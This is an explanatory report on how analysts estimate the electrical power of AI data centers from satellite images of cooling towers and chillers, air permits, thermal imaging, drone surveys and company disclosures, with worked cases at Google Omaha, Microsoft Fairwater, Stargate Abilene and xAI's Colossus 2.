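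In a cooling tower, the water is in direct contact with the air, according to Big Ladder Software's documentation for simulating building equipment. This makes towers very effective, because evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, so a tower can remove 1 MW of heat by evaporating about 0.4 kilograms of water a second. A dry cooler can only warm the air. At a 10 °C rise, it needs about 100 kilograms of air a second to remove the same megawatt, and it can't cool the water below the outdoor temperature. A chiller can cool the water further, but its compressor uses a lot of electricity.

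### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a regression, a formula that predicts how much heat a unit can remove based on its number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. For an air-cooled chiller, the regression uses the number of fans, while cooling towers have a separate model. Fans are a sensible predictor because a unit has to move more air to remove more heat.

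Two formulas then convert cooling capacity to electrical power:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from equipment other than servers, such as power supplies and lighting, so the cooling capacity should be somewhere between IT power and facility power.

According to a rule of thumb in SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2*, the cooling system takes 60–80% of the electricity that doesn't go to IT equipment, which leaves 20–40% for electrical losses, lighting and offices. At a PUE of 1.4, a site uses 0.4 watts on top of each watt of IT power, so the remainder is 0.08 to 0.16 watts. If the cooling equipment has to remove all of that as heat, the overhead (the ratio of heat removed to IT power) is 1.08 to 1.16. At a PUE of 1.2, it is 1.04 to 1.08. A slightly wrong choice of overhead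 therefore causes only a small error in the estimate of IT power.

Suppose an image shows 50 chillers and the regression gives a cooling capacity of 2 MW for each, or 100 MW in total. Dividing by an overhead of 1.1 gives 91 MW of IT power. Facility power is then 109 MW at the default peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, or 127 MW at the default of 1.4 for everyone else.

Epoch AI derived these defaults from several figures for ordinary PUE. The Uptime Institute reports an average of 1.44 for data centers of at least 30 MW, and another source gives 1.35 for a typical leased data center. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025. Peak PUE should be slightly higher than the average because cooling takes more power on hot days.

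### Google Omaha, with a correction

Epoch AI applies the tower model to Google's site in Omaha. It describes a close-up of one building with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and reports that the model gives 210.5 MW of cooling. It compares this estimate with the site's draft air permit, which covers the towers because droplets escaping from them carry dissolved solids into the air. The permit lists a maximum water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute.

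To convert this flow to heat, Epoch AI uses the cooling tower ton, an industry unit that corresponds to 3 gallons a minute and 15,000 BTU an hour, or 4,396 watts:

144,480 gallons a minute / 3 = 48,160 tower tons

48,160 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW

The convention assumes that the water cools by 10 °F (5.6 °C) in the tower. Three gallons of water weigh about 25 pounds, and each pound releases one BTU for every degree Fahrenheit it cools, so a flow of three gallons a minute releases 250 BTU a minute, or 15,000 an hour. If the water cooled by 12 °F instead, the same flow would carry away 254 MW, so even an exact flow in a permit gives only an approximate cooling capacity.

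The two results differ by less than 1%, but the permit's figure covers twice as many towers. The *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), which Nebraska's environment department (NDEE) prepared for the permit, lists 14 towers in two buildings. Each tower has two cells rated at 5,160 gallons a minute each, so the 28 cells total 144,480 gallons a minute. The seven towers of one building therefore account for about 106 MW.

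Either the description is wrong and Epoch AI's 210.5 MW is also for both buildings, or the model overestimated the capacity by a factor of two. The first is much more likely. On its page for the site, Epoch AI estimates 79 MW of IT power for each of the first two buildings, which would hardly need 210 MW of cooling each. The backup generators in the permit also fit the lower figure. The 81 main engines can burn about 2,016 million BTU of diesel an hour, equal to 591 MW of heat. At 40% efficiency, they could supply about 236 MW of electricity. That is enough for two buildings with 79 MW of IT power each and some spare generators, but not for two that need 210 MW of cooling each.

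A document about another Google site implies a similar size for a single building. Epoch AI assumes that a 100 MW expansion of that site's power connection is entirely for the fifth building. Dividing 100 MW by a peak PUE of 1.2 gives 83 MW of IT power.

The model therefore seems to have estimated the towers' capacity well, at about 15 MW per tower. But their total capacity of 105 MW is 1.33 times the 79 MW of IT power, which is more than heat from power supplies and lighting should require. If one of the seven towers is a spare, the other six provide 90 MW, and the ratio falls to 1.14. The compressors of any chillers inside the building would also add heat for the towers to remove. Dividing 105 MW by an overhead of 1.06, without accounting for spare towers or chillers, would give 99 MW of IT power, a quarter more than Epoch AI's estimate.

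### How accurate the estimates are

Product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on the conditions in which it runs. In building simulations, the chiller model in IES's *Electric Air-cooled Chillers* uses performance curves to adjust a chiller's capacity when conditions differ from those of its official rating. A cooling tower's capacity also depends on its fan speed, which, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, can't be determined from an image.

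Epoch AI has not seen errors as large as a factor of two in practice, except where it used the wrong model. In two cases, apparently including Omaha, it found the true cooling capacity and describes its estimates as near-perfect. In other cases it compared the model's predictions with values from another method, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. The predictions were between 77% and 118% of those values. Further analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates will be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For an estimate of 200 MW, this means an 80% chance that the true figure is between 143 and 280 MW.

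The 77–118% range may understate the model's error at new sites, because Epoch AI tuned the model using the same reference data. The largest error was higher before the tuning, and some of the improvement may come from quirks of those particular sites. A fairer test would leave the model unchanged and compare its predictions with permits and chip counts that become available later. Until someone does that, the factor of 1.4 is a safer guide for a new site, though it could also be too optimistic for equipment that differs from that at the reference sites.

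Errors at individual sites partly cancel in a total if they are independent. If the power estimates for ten sites of equal size were each uncertain by a factor of 1.4, their combined power would be uncertain by about 11%. But some errors are shared between sites. Epoch AI lists the Omaha permit as its source for another Google site because the two data centers are similar. If Epoch AI misread that permit, or if the other site's towers are different, averaging won't remove the error.

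Estimates can span a wide range when a site has more than one type of cooling equipment. Colossus 1 in Memphis uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. The Federation considers this consistent with the published 300 MW, but a range this wide would be consistent with almost any other plausible figure too. The 300 MW is also the planned grid supply, which leaves out the gas turbines.

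A rough estimate can be enough to disprove a claim. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, but Epoch AI's satellite image showed only about 350 MW of cooling capacity at the time. Even twice that capacity, about 700 MW, would have fallen short of 1 GW.

### Fairwater and the wrong equipment type

These error ranges don't apply if the analyst uses the model for the wrong type of equipment. Epoch AI originally estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin because it applied the cooling tower model to equipment that doesn't evaporate water. CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says* gives the capacity as 337.6 MW. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now estimates 369 MW of IT power for the first building. The original estimate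 was therefore about four times too high.

The size of the error makes sense given the number of fans. Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 meters) across, on cooling "fins" at the sides of the data center. This cooling system is closed, loses no water to evaporation, and serves over 90% of the capacity. heise online's *Microsoft unveils the "world's most powerful data center"* describes finned water pipes under the fans, which would make the units dry coolers, although Epoch AI calls them air-cooled condensers. The tower model doesn't apply to either type.

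If the model's result for Omaha covers both buildings, it works out to about 7.5 MW per fan. Fairwater's fans have 23% more area, so a tower fan of that size would handle about 9.2 MW, and 172 of them would handle 1.6 GW. This is close to Epoch AI's 1.5 GW, though Epoch AI may not have counted exactly the same fans. If the Omaha result covered only one building, the same calculation would give 3.2 GW, which is another reason to think it covers both. Each fan at Fairwater actually serves only about 2 MW of IT power.

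Dividing power by floor space is a quick check that needs only the size of the building, and it shows how unrealistic the original result was. The data center has 1.2 million square feet (111,000 square meters) of space, so 1.5 GW would mean 13.5 kilowatts per square meter. The capacity that CRN reports comes to 3 kilowatts per square meter. Google's third building in Omaha has the same density, based on the 87 MW and about 29,000 square meters that Cleanview lists.

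Estimates for Fairwater have remained unusually uncertain. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW by late 2027 from four buildings, and warned that its figures for the site were more speculative than its others. By July 2026, Epoch AI expected 737 MW of IT power from the first two buildings in February 2027 and 2,263 MW from eleven buildings in 2028. Some of this change is due to a new plan for the campus.

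Epoch AI doesn't list the cooling model among its methods for the Wisconsin site, but its *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists the model for a sister site in Georgia, along with drone images and company disclosures. Drone images are particularly helpful here because they can show what is underneath the fans.

### Spare units and new designs

Spare cooling units can lead to overestimates of a site's power. Operators need to repair chillers without stopping the computers, so they install more than the load requires. If a hall needs ten chillers and has twelve, a simple count overestimates its power by 20%. The spares look like the others from above, and the operator may run all twelve at reduced load. Tuning the model on real sites may have corrected for a typical number of spares, but it can't correct for an owner that installs unusually many or few.

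Design changes can make the estimate too low instead. Some newer chips work with warmer cooling water, and a chiller can remove more heat if it doesn't have to make the water as cold. According to Refindustry, Johnson Controls, which makes cooling equipment, claims that its own design needs 27% fewer chillers with warmer water. If this is right, a site that used to need 100 chillers would need 73, and a model based on the old temperature would underestimate the site's power by 27%.

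Even Google, whose buildings have been fairly uniform, is changing its designs. At Google's site in Council Bluffs, Iowa, the tower models vary slightly between buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*. The third building has seven towers, like the first two, but they are further apart. A researcher who saw the gaps might have expected more towers. A July 2026 public notice, the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's *Westwood Solutions LLC*, describes a proposal for 24 more two-cell towers at Omaha. Because 24 isn't a multiple of seven, an analyst shouldn't assume each new building will have as many towers as the old ones.

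Google is also building a data center in Wilbarger County, Texas, that will use air cooling instead of water (ITPro, *Google talks up new Texas data center that uses minimal water*). More companies may have to do the same. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) found that many US communities don't have enough spare water capacity to supply data centers on the hottest days of the year. The shortage can force operators to use dry cooling, which is less efficient and adds to electricity demand when the grid is already under strain.

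A switch to dry cooling changes both formulas, because it requires a different estimate of capacity per fan and may make the default peak PUE too low. A hyperscaler's site with 300 MW of IT power would have 360 MW of facility power at the default of 1.2, but 420 MW if air cooling raised its peak PUE to 1.4. An analyst who recognizes the equipment can adapt the model to such sites.

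## Telling whether a site is running, and how hard

Cooling equipment, substations and permits show how much power a data center could use, but not how much it is using. Anyone who assumes every finished building is running will count some chips months before they arrive.

By default, Epoch AI guesses that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. Occasionally an ordinary satellite image provides better evidence. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* concludes that two of the site's buildings are operating, based on colored motion artifacts on many of their cooling fans and cars parked at the entrances. The colors appear because many satellites record red, green and blue light a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning blade is in a slightly different place in each color's image.

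The Federation of American Scientists thinks optical images are better for tracking construction than activity, since vehicles may be the only visible sign that a site is working, and they only show that staff are probably there. Running cooling fans are stronger evidence than vehicles, because a building with no heat to remove has little reason to run them. But engineers also test fans before a site opens, and a moving fan doesn't show how much heat it is removing.

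### What a thermal camera records

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, so it also works at night. Cooling equipment that is removing heat is usually warmer than equipment that is switched off, and transformers warm up under load.

The thermal camera can't see through roofs. SlashGear's *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns* says it doesn't work like an X-ray, although The National titled its 2026 article *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings*. Most of a data center's heat leaves through the cooling system, so the roof above the chips may be no warmer than a warehouse's.

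It is also hard to estimate megawatts from a thermal image. A surface at 37 °C radiates about 64 watts per square meter more than the same surface at 27 °C. If a data center drawing 100 MW has 10,000 square meters of cooling equipment at the higher temperature, the extra radiation is 0.64 MW, less than 1% of the heat. Air and water vapor carry away nearly all the rest, and the camera records little of that directly.

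The analyst would have to infer the other 99% from surface temperatures, which also depend on sun, wind and fan speed. If the fans speed up as the load rises, a chiller may remove much more heat without getting much warmer. A cooling tower can look cooler than a dry cooler that removes the same amount of heat, because evaporation works at lower temperatures. Comparing images of the same equipment on similar nights removes some of these problems. A single image is much better at showing whether equipment is on than how hard it is working.

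Resolution limits what free thermal images can show. HAQAST (2025), a NASA air quality research team, looked at the QTS Atlanta 1 data center with the thermal sensor on Landsat 8, a US government satellite. The sensor's pixels are 100 meters wide, so a large 29,000-square-meter hall covers only about three. At best, such an image could show that a whole building is warm.

### SatVu's satellites

The British company SatVu sells thermal images with 3.5-meter pixels, so about 2,400 pixels would cover the same hall. A 12-meter generator container is three or four pixels long, and individual fans on a chiller are far too small to see. An analyst therefore still needs a sharp optical image to identify the equipment.

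SatVu's main example of a data center is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* gives the site's consumption as 700 MW. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports the company's claim that its image shows heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and reveals which parts of the campus are active or dormant.

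SatVu describes this as a near-real-time view, but the image was about two years old when the company released it in December 2025. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* explains that it came from HotSat-1, the company's first satellite, whose camera later failed. HotSat-1 worked for only six months, in 2023.

The Rockdale image makes it plausible that thermal satellites can distinguish active from idle equipment at a very large site. It's a weak test, though, because SatVu's account doesn't check the image against the mine's meter readings to confirm that the parts that looked dormant really were. AI data centers may also use different cooling equipment from a bitcoin mine.

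SatVu launched its second satellite, HotSat-2, on March 30, 2026, and started commercial operations on June 29. SlashGear reports that the satellite recorded activity at an oil refinery in Cuba two days before the authorities announced it. The announcement provides some outside confirmation, but a refinery is easier to observe than a data center because its furnaces and flares are hundreds of degrees hotter than a data center's chillers.

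SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that heat often reveals that a data center has opened, days or weeks before a public announcement, but it names no data center where this happened. It also promises continuous monitoring regardless of the weather, but clouds block thermal infrared and a single satellite can't watch a site continuously. The company hopes to offer up to 20 passes a day once it has more satellites.

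### Drone flights over two data centers

Drones have provided more relevant tests. SynMax charges $1,000 for a thermal drone visit, in which the drone flies close enough to show which cooling units are warm.

At the Nebius campus in Vineland, New Jersey, the first 50 MW building was reported to have started up in October 2025, but its cooling units were all cold when a drone flew over on March 9, 2026. A second 50 MW building was reported as operational from February, but SynMax found it in an early stage of construction. Anyone relying on the reported status would have counted 100 MW of capacity that wasn't running.

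The opposite happened in Red Oak, Texas, where Compass Data Centers plans a campus of seven 52 MW units. The data provider IIR listed one unit as under construction, with a startup date of February 28, 2026. SynMax's thermal images showed it already running on January 21.

SynMax sells these visits and chose which ones to publish, so the two cases don't show how often its readings are right. The Vineland result has some independent support, since SemiAnalysis reported that workers were still installing chillers there in mid-December. Epoch AI, which doesn't sell drone flights, also sometimes uses thermal drone images to work out when a data center starts operating.

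Counting warm units can give a rough upper limit on the load. If 10 of 50 identical chillers are running, the hall can't be using more than about a fifth of its cooling capacity for long. If all 50 are warm, the load could be almost anything, because operators often spread the work over every unit. Counting running turbines can limit the estimate in the same way. The 15 that Floodlight saw running at Southaven could have generated at most about 275 MW if they were average-sized for the site.

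### Where the 68–99 terawatt-hours come from

Researchers estimating electricity use for hundreds of sites have had to assume how hard the sites run. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, *Nature Sustainability*, November 16, 2026) estimates that 403 large US data centers used between 68 and 99 terawatt-hours (TWh, or million MWh) from May 2024 to April 2025. Its central estimate is 82 TWh, about 1.8% of US electricity consumption.

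According to the June preprint, the data company Baxtel supplied a list of 675 sites. The researchers matched the addresses with building outlines from OpenStreetMap, a free online map, and used satellite and aerial images to check that each building could reasonably be a hyperscale data center. They kept the 403 sites for which they could get the floor area. Images therefore had a smaller role than Brownstein suggests in Harvard's announcement, which says the researchers used satellite imagery to build the list.

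Baxtel also supplied the power capacity of 397 of these sites. The researchers estimated the capacity of the other six with a statistical model based on floor area, climate and grid region. Leaving those six out changes the total by about 1%, so the result depends almost entirely on Baxtel's capacity figures and the assumed load.

The calculation itself is short. The sites have an average facility power of 39.9 MW, so at full load all year they would use:

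403 × 39.9 MW × 8,760 hours = 141 TWh

Guidi and colleagues then multiply this by the share of capacity that an average site uses over the year. They don't know that share, so they try four values.

| Average load, as a share of capacity | Assumption behind it | Electricity a year |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | Ordinary servers, in a building designed for their rated maximum power | 68 TWh |
| 58% | Ordinary servers, in a building designed for their measured maximum power | 82 TWh |
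| 66.3% | The average load of a server, applied to the whole facility | 93 TWh |
| 70% | More AI work, which keeps the equipment busier | 99 TWh |

The third value assumes that servers run at full power 48.8% of the time and draw 34.2% of full power the rest of the time, which gives 0.488 + 0.512 × 0.342 = 0.663. Guidi and colleagues include it so that readers can compare the results with those of earlier studies, but they think it is probably too high for a whole facility. Owners install enough electrical equipment for the hottest days, add a safety margin and leave room for more servers, so the average load is a smaller share of the building's capacity.

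The range is wide because nobody outside the companies knows how hard the sites run. Adding more sites wouldn't narrow it, because the same assumed load applies to every site. If that load is 20% too high, the total is also 20% too high.

Guidi and colleagues checked their central value of 58% using regional estimates of PUE and got a similar average load of 59%, with regional values from 54% to 64%. The check can't replace a measurement, because it also relies on assumptions about how busy the servers are and how much spare capacity owners build. Epoch AI's assumption that data centers draw 60–80% of their capacity would give 85–113 TWh for the same sites. That assumption may suit AI data centers better than this sample, which includes many ordinary cloud sites.

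Guidi told Connecticut Public that the paper provides "a floor estimate" (*Data center climate emissions are worse than previously thought, Harvard study finds*, 2026), but the preprint explicitly doesn't call the totals a lower bound. Missing sites make the total too low, but the assumed load could make it too high. The national figure is probably an underestimate, since 272 of the sites on Baxtel's list are missing, but the figure for the 403 sites could be wrong in either direction.

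The averages are even less helpful for a single self-built AI site, because a new campus may use 5% of its capacity while technicians install the racks and 90% a few months later. Guidi and colleagues also couldn't tell AI computing from other work at any of the sites.

### Who has the meter readings

Electricity meter readings would largely show whether a site is running and how hard. A site with 100 MW of facility power uses 420 gigawatt-hours a year at the lowest load in the study and 613 at the highest, and its electricity bills would show the actual figure. Monthly readings would also show when the site started up and how quickly its load grew.

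The utility has these readings for every site that buys power from it. Dominion Energy estimates that data centers bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold last year, according to Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*. The study's 142 Virginia sites account for about 15% of the state's sales. The two figures cover different customers, areas and periods, so the gap doesn't measure the study's error. But Dominion can use the amounts it billed, while the researchers had to work from capacities.

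Utilities rarely publish a single customer's electricity use. According to Grist, federal surveys generally divide electricity sales into residential, commercial, industrial and transportation, with no category for data centers. A Senate bill would direct the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, to measure how much electricity data centers use. National or state totals would improve studies like Guidi's, but they wouldn't show whether a particular campus was running.

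If a site generates its own power, the utility has no record of that part of the load. The owner knows the output, and the gas supplier knows how much fuel it delivered. The satellite estimates of nitrogen oxides from xAI's turbines at Southaven are a partial substitute, because turbines emit only while they are running. The estimates are hard to convert to megawatts, because halving the load and installing better pollution controls can both halve emissions.

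### Can the load show what the chips are doing?

Power readings taken every second could reveal what kind of work the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips each process a share of the data and then exchange results before starting the next step. Chips use less power while they wait for the exchange, and because they all wait at about the same time, the cluster's power draw drops and rises with each step.

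If 100,000 chips each draw 300 watts less at the same time during the exchange, the load falls by 30 MW. If the same chips are answering separate requests and switch between high and low power at random times, the changes nearly cancel, and the load typically fluctuates by only about 0.05 MW. Inference load should therefore be much smoother than training load from second to second, though it may rise and fall over the day as people wake up and go to bed.

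Guidi and colleagues note that training and inference have different load profiles over time. Heim and colleagues argue that a cloud supplier could probably tell them apart, but their argument relies only partly on power data, and an outsider has none of the supplier's other data. No outsider seems to have publicly shown that they can distinguish training from inference by a data center's load. SatVu and SynMax claim to detect which equipment is active, which is a much easier task.

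Thermal images are unlikely to reveal power swings that last only seconds, because each image shows one moment and the water in the cooling system evens out such brief changes. A sensor elsewhere on the local grid might detect large swings as small changes in voltage, but it would also detect changes caused by other customers. The best place to measure is the site's own connection, though the utility or grid operator would have to install a fast enough meter there and agree to share the data.

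Even those readings could be misleading. Rapid swings strain generators and grid equipment, so operators have reason to smooth them. Batteries such as the Megapacks at Colossus 1 can supply power during the peaks and recharge during the dips. Operators can also make chips do useless calculations while they wait. Either method could make a training run look like steady inference at the meter, even if the operator isn't trying to hide it. Reinforcement learning is also harder to recognize as training because it includes a lot of inference. The model generates many answers and then learns from their scores.

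## Combining the sources at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas

An analyst usually has several rough estimates of a data center's power rather than one good measurement. The estimates are based on a company's announcement, the number of chips, the chillers or the substation, and they disagree. Epoch AI had six for Stargate Abilene, a campus of eight similar buildings in Texas.

Crusoe develops and operates the Abilene campus and Oracle leases it, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*. Oracle also owns the chips. OpenAI only uses the campus, so it isn't a self-built data center. It is still useful for showing how the methods work together, because these companies have disclosed enough to check one estimate against another.

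### Six estimates for one building

Epoch AI made six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent figure. Some estimates are direct reports of power capacity, while others come from its cooling and chip models. Its methodology gives the range but not the individual values. Readers can calculate similar estimates from published figures, though these may not be the same six.

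| Evidence | Calculation | Facility power per building |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capacity of the campus | 1,200 MW / 8 | 150 MW |
| Crusoe's figure for IT power | 103 MW × 1.4 | 144 MW |
| Crusoe's figure for chips | 50,000 × 1.91 kW × 1.14 × 1.4 | 152 MW |
| Two substations | (200 MW + 1,000 MW) / 8 | 150 MW |
| Gas plant, if it is for two buildings | 360 MW / 2 | 180 MW |

The 1.4 in the second and third rows is Epoch AI's default peak PUE. The third row also uses the power per chip, which is a server's power divided by the number of chips in it. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), SpaceX's prospectus lists about 110,000 chips of the same type at Colossus 2, using about 210 MW. That is 1.91 kW per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for IT equipment outside the AI servers.

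The gas plant is the weakest evidence. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) lists an air permit application for the first two buildings, which would get 180 MW each if they split the plant's 360 MW. But some of the turbines may be spares, and if the plant serves all eight buildings, each would get only 45 MW.

Epoch AI also applied its cooling model to the air-cooled chillers, which have 24 fans each. Chillers are less precise evidence than a chip count, but they show what the builders have installed.

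The chosen 147 MW can't be the average of the six estimates. If it were, the estimates would add up to 882 MW. Subtracting the lowest and highest would leave 553 MW for the other four, an average of 138 MW, which is less than the lowest estimate. Epoch AI must have weighted some sources more than others or used something like the median.

In an average of independent estimates, each estimate's weight should be inversely proportional to the square of its error, so an estimate with a 40% error should get a sixteenth of the weight of one with a 10% error. A rough estimate based on cooling therefore hardly changes the result when the number of chips is known. Its main use is to reveal large mistakes, such as assuming a building is fully equipped when it has only half the planned equipment.

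The chosen figure is also close to the total power per building calculated from Crusoe's IT power figure. Epoch AI previously put the first four buildings at 421 MW of IT power, or 105 MW each, which gives 147 MW per building at a peak PUE of 1.4. It now uses Crusoe's figure of 103 MW per building, which would give 144 MW at the same PUE.

### Which estimates are independent

Four of the five results in the table are within 8 MW of each other, but they are not independent. Crusoe is the source of both the IT power and the number of chips. Its engineers presumably planned the power supply around the chips, so these two figures should agree even if the company later installed something else. The campus total and the substations belong to the same plan. Epoch AI cites the construction company Mortenson for details of the substations, but Mortenson was building what its customer had ordered.

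The estimates also share an assumption about cooling and other overhead, a peak PUE of 1.4. If the true value were 1.3, the 144 MW in the table would fall to 134 MW and the 152 MW to 141 MW. The cooling estimate also depends on peak PUE and would fall by the same 7%, so agreement between the three methods can't show that 1.4 is right.

The effect of shared errors can be calculated. If n estimates are equally uncertain, with an error variance of σ² each and a correlation of ρ between their errors, then:

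variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n

Suppose each of six estimates has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If their errors are independent, their average has an 80% chance of being within a factor of about 1.15. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, that factor rises to about 1.29. Adding more estimates with the same correlation could only reduce it to 1.27, the same as averaging two independent estimates.

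An analyst who uses turbine orders to check estimates of Abilene's power capacity can easily count the same evidence twice. Crusoe has ordered 29 turbines from GE Vernova, totaling nearly 1 GW, but hasn't said where they will go. Cleanview thinks most or all could be for Abilene, because together with 180 MW of other turbines they would match the planned 1.2 GW. Dividing the combined 1,180 MW by eight gives 147.5 MW per building, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure. The match adds no support for that figure, because Cleanview used the planned total to infer where the turbines might go.

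The chiller count is the most independent evidence, because it comes from an image rather than from anything Crusoe has said. But Epoch AI tuned its cooling model on sites where it had another estimate of power. If Abilene was one of them, some of the agreement between the cooling-based estimate and the others comes from that tuning.

### If one firm had done everything

Some of the best evidence exists only because the companies at Abilene have different roles. Crusoe, which needs to attract tenants and investors, published the power capacity and number of chips in its 2024 impact report. OpenAI announced that Oracle had begun delivering the first racks in June 2025. An Oracle executive said on the company's September 2026 earnings call that six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, "have now been delivered to the customer". That is 103 MW per building, the same as Crusoe's figure.

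Oracle's statement is better evidence of the number of finished buildings than of the power of each, since Oracle may have multiplied Crusoe's design figure by six. But a firm that built the campus for itself would have no delivery to announce and might have no reason to mention the site on an earnings call.

An owner that occupied its own building would still need an air permit, and satellites could still photograph the chillers, substations and turbines. Epoch AI dates the second building's opening to December 24, 2025, partly from a state filing about the interior work, and such an owner would probably have to file something similar. Contractors such as Mortenson might also describe their work.

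Without the companies' figures for chips and IT power, the estimate would depend mostly on the cooling equipment. A factor of 1.4 either way from 103 MW gives a range of 74 to 144 MW of IT power per building, or about 590 to 1,150 MW for all eight. The errors wouldn't average out across the campus, because the buildings have the same design and a mistake about one chiller would apply to every building.

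An integrated firm can still choose to disclose as much as Crusoe and Oracle did. SpaceX's prospectus gives the chips and megawatts of each cluster at Colossus 2. But a firm that isn't raising money from the public has less reason to publish such figures.

### How many buildings are running?

Combining sources narrowed down the size of each building, but Epoch AI made a larger error about how many were in use. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four of the eight buildings were operational and that the site's capacity was 0.6 GW. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which fits two buildings with about 100 MW of IT power each, or roughly 0.3 GW of facility power in total.

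The highest of the six power estimates is only 37% above the lowest, whereas counting four buildings instead of two doubled the site's estimated capacity. The third and fourth buildings looked complete in a March 24 image, although fewer cars were parked there than at the first two. Epoch AI now estimates that they started operating on May 23, but Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cites a Crusoe press release to report that they weren't online in June.

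The current figure of 824 MW of IT power also includes an inference. Oracle has confirmed six buildings but gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI assumes that these opened by November 1. In March the eighth building looked roughly as the third had in September, and Epoch AI allowed seven months from that stage to operation, based on an April opening for the third building. With the later date of May 23, the same comparison gives November 18, and if Cleanview is right about June, it gives December or later.

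Sources also disagree about when the first two buildings started operating. SynMax confirmed with thermal drone images that both were operating. The data provider IIR dates their start to July 31, 2025, and Crusoe dates it to September 30. Epoch AI dates the first building's start to September 26 and the second's to almost three months later. Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions, since Epoch AI notes that some companies call a site operational when it starts to draw power, and others when the first computing cluster is online.

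IIR also puts each building at 120 MW, which is 17% more than Crusoe's IT power and 18% less than Epoch AI's facility power. Without knowing whether IIR meant IT power or facility power, an analyst can't tell whether its figure is too high or too low.

### Which campus reached a gigawatt first?

The same problem of definitions comes up when trackers compare campuses. Cleanview reports that Amazon's New Carlisle site passed 1 GW in March 2026, ahead of Abilene. Epoch AI put New Carlisle at 690,000 H100e on March 23, and it gives the site 1,037 MW of IT power at 818,000 H100e. If IT power rose in proportion to H100e, the site had about 875 MW of IT power in March, which is below 1 GW, but about 1,050 MW of facility power at Amazon's default peak PUE of 1.2.

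The two trackers therefore agree if Cleanview means facility power. In IT power, New Carlisle would have passed 1 GW only around June. Cleanview also says that New Carlisle had five times as much capacity as Abilene in March, but this comparison may mix the two measures. In Epoch AI's figures, New Carlisle had 4.2 times Abilene's IT power and 3.6 times its facility power. Dividing New Carlisle's facility power by Abilene's IT power gives about five.

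Definitions of power explain less of the disagreement with SemiAnalysis. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) called Colossus 2 the "First Gigawatt Datacenter In The World" in *xAI's Colossus 2*. This was a forecast, since they counted only 119 chillers there, with roughly 200 MW of cooling. Epoch AI later estimated that New Carlisle reached a gigawatt first, whether measured by IT power or facility power. SemiAnalysis had expected Colossus 2 to grow faster than it did.

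According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026), a SemiAnalysis ranking from around the start of 2026 puts New Carlisle only fourth. This is mainly because SemiAnalysis counts several campuses as one if fast networks let them train a model together. Its top two entries are groups of Google campuses around Omaha and Columbus, Ohio. It estimates that the Columbus group has more than 1 GW, of which only about 500 MW is for AI. Epoch AI lists Google's Columbus and New Albany sites separately and estimates only their AI computing.

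Trackers can draw the boundary of a single campus differently. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW. Epoch AI lists Microsoft's part as a separate data center, but a tracker that grouped sites by developer could reasonably combine the two, because Crusoe is building both.

Agreement between trackers needs the same scrutiny as agreement between sources. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers at Colossus 2 about two weeks after SemiAnalysis had counted 119, and both converted their counts to about 200 MW. The similar totals confirm the count, but both trackers could have made the same mistake about each chiller's capacity. The Federation of American Scientists' study is even less independent of Epoch AI, because its author had worked on Epoch AI's database and drew on that work.

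### Musk's gigawatt

On January 17, 2026, Musk announced on X that Colossus 2 was operational as the first gigawatt training cluster in the world, and that it would grow to 1.5 GW in April. The next day, Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* repeated the claim. The post and the article are not independent sources, because both rely on Musk's word.

3DTested reports that the site's roughly 350 MW of cooling wasn't enough to run the advertised 550,000 chips at full power, even in winter. On January 19, Epoch AI forecast that the site would reach 1 GW by May. Epoch AI's later timeline gives the following figures, with facility power calculated using a peak PUE of 1.4.

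| Date in 2026 | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|
| January 13 | 239 MW | 335 MW |
| April 6 | 490 MW | 686 MW |
| June 15 | 946 MW | 1,324 MW |
| Late November | 1,246 MW | 1,744 MW |

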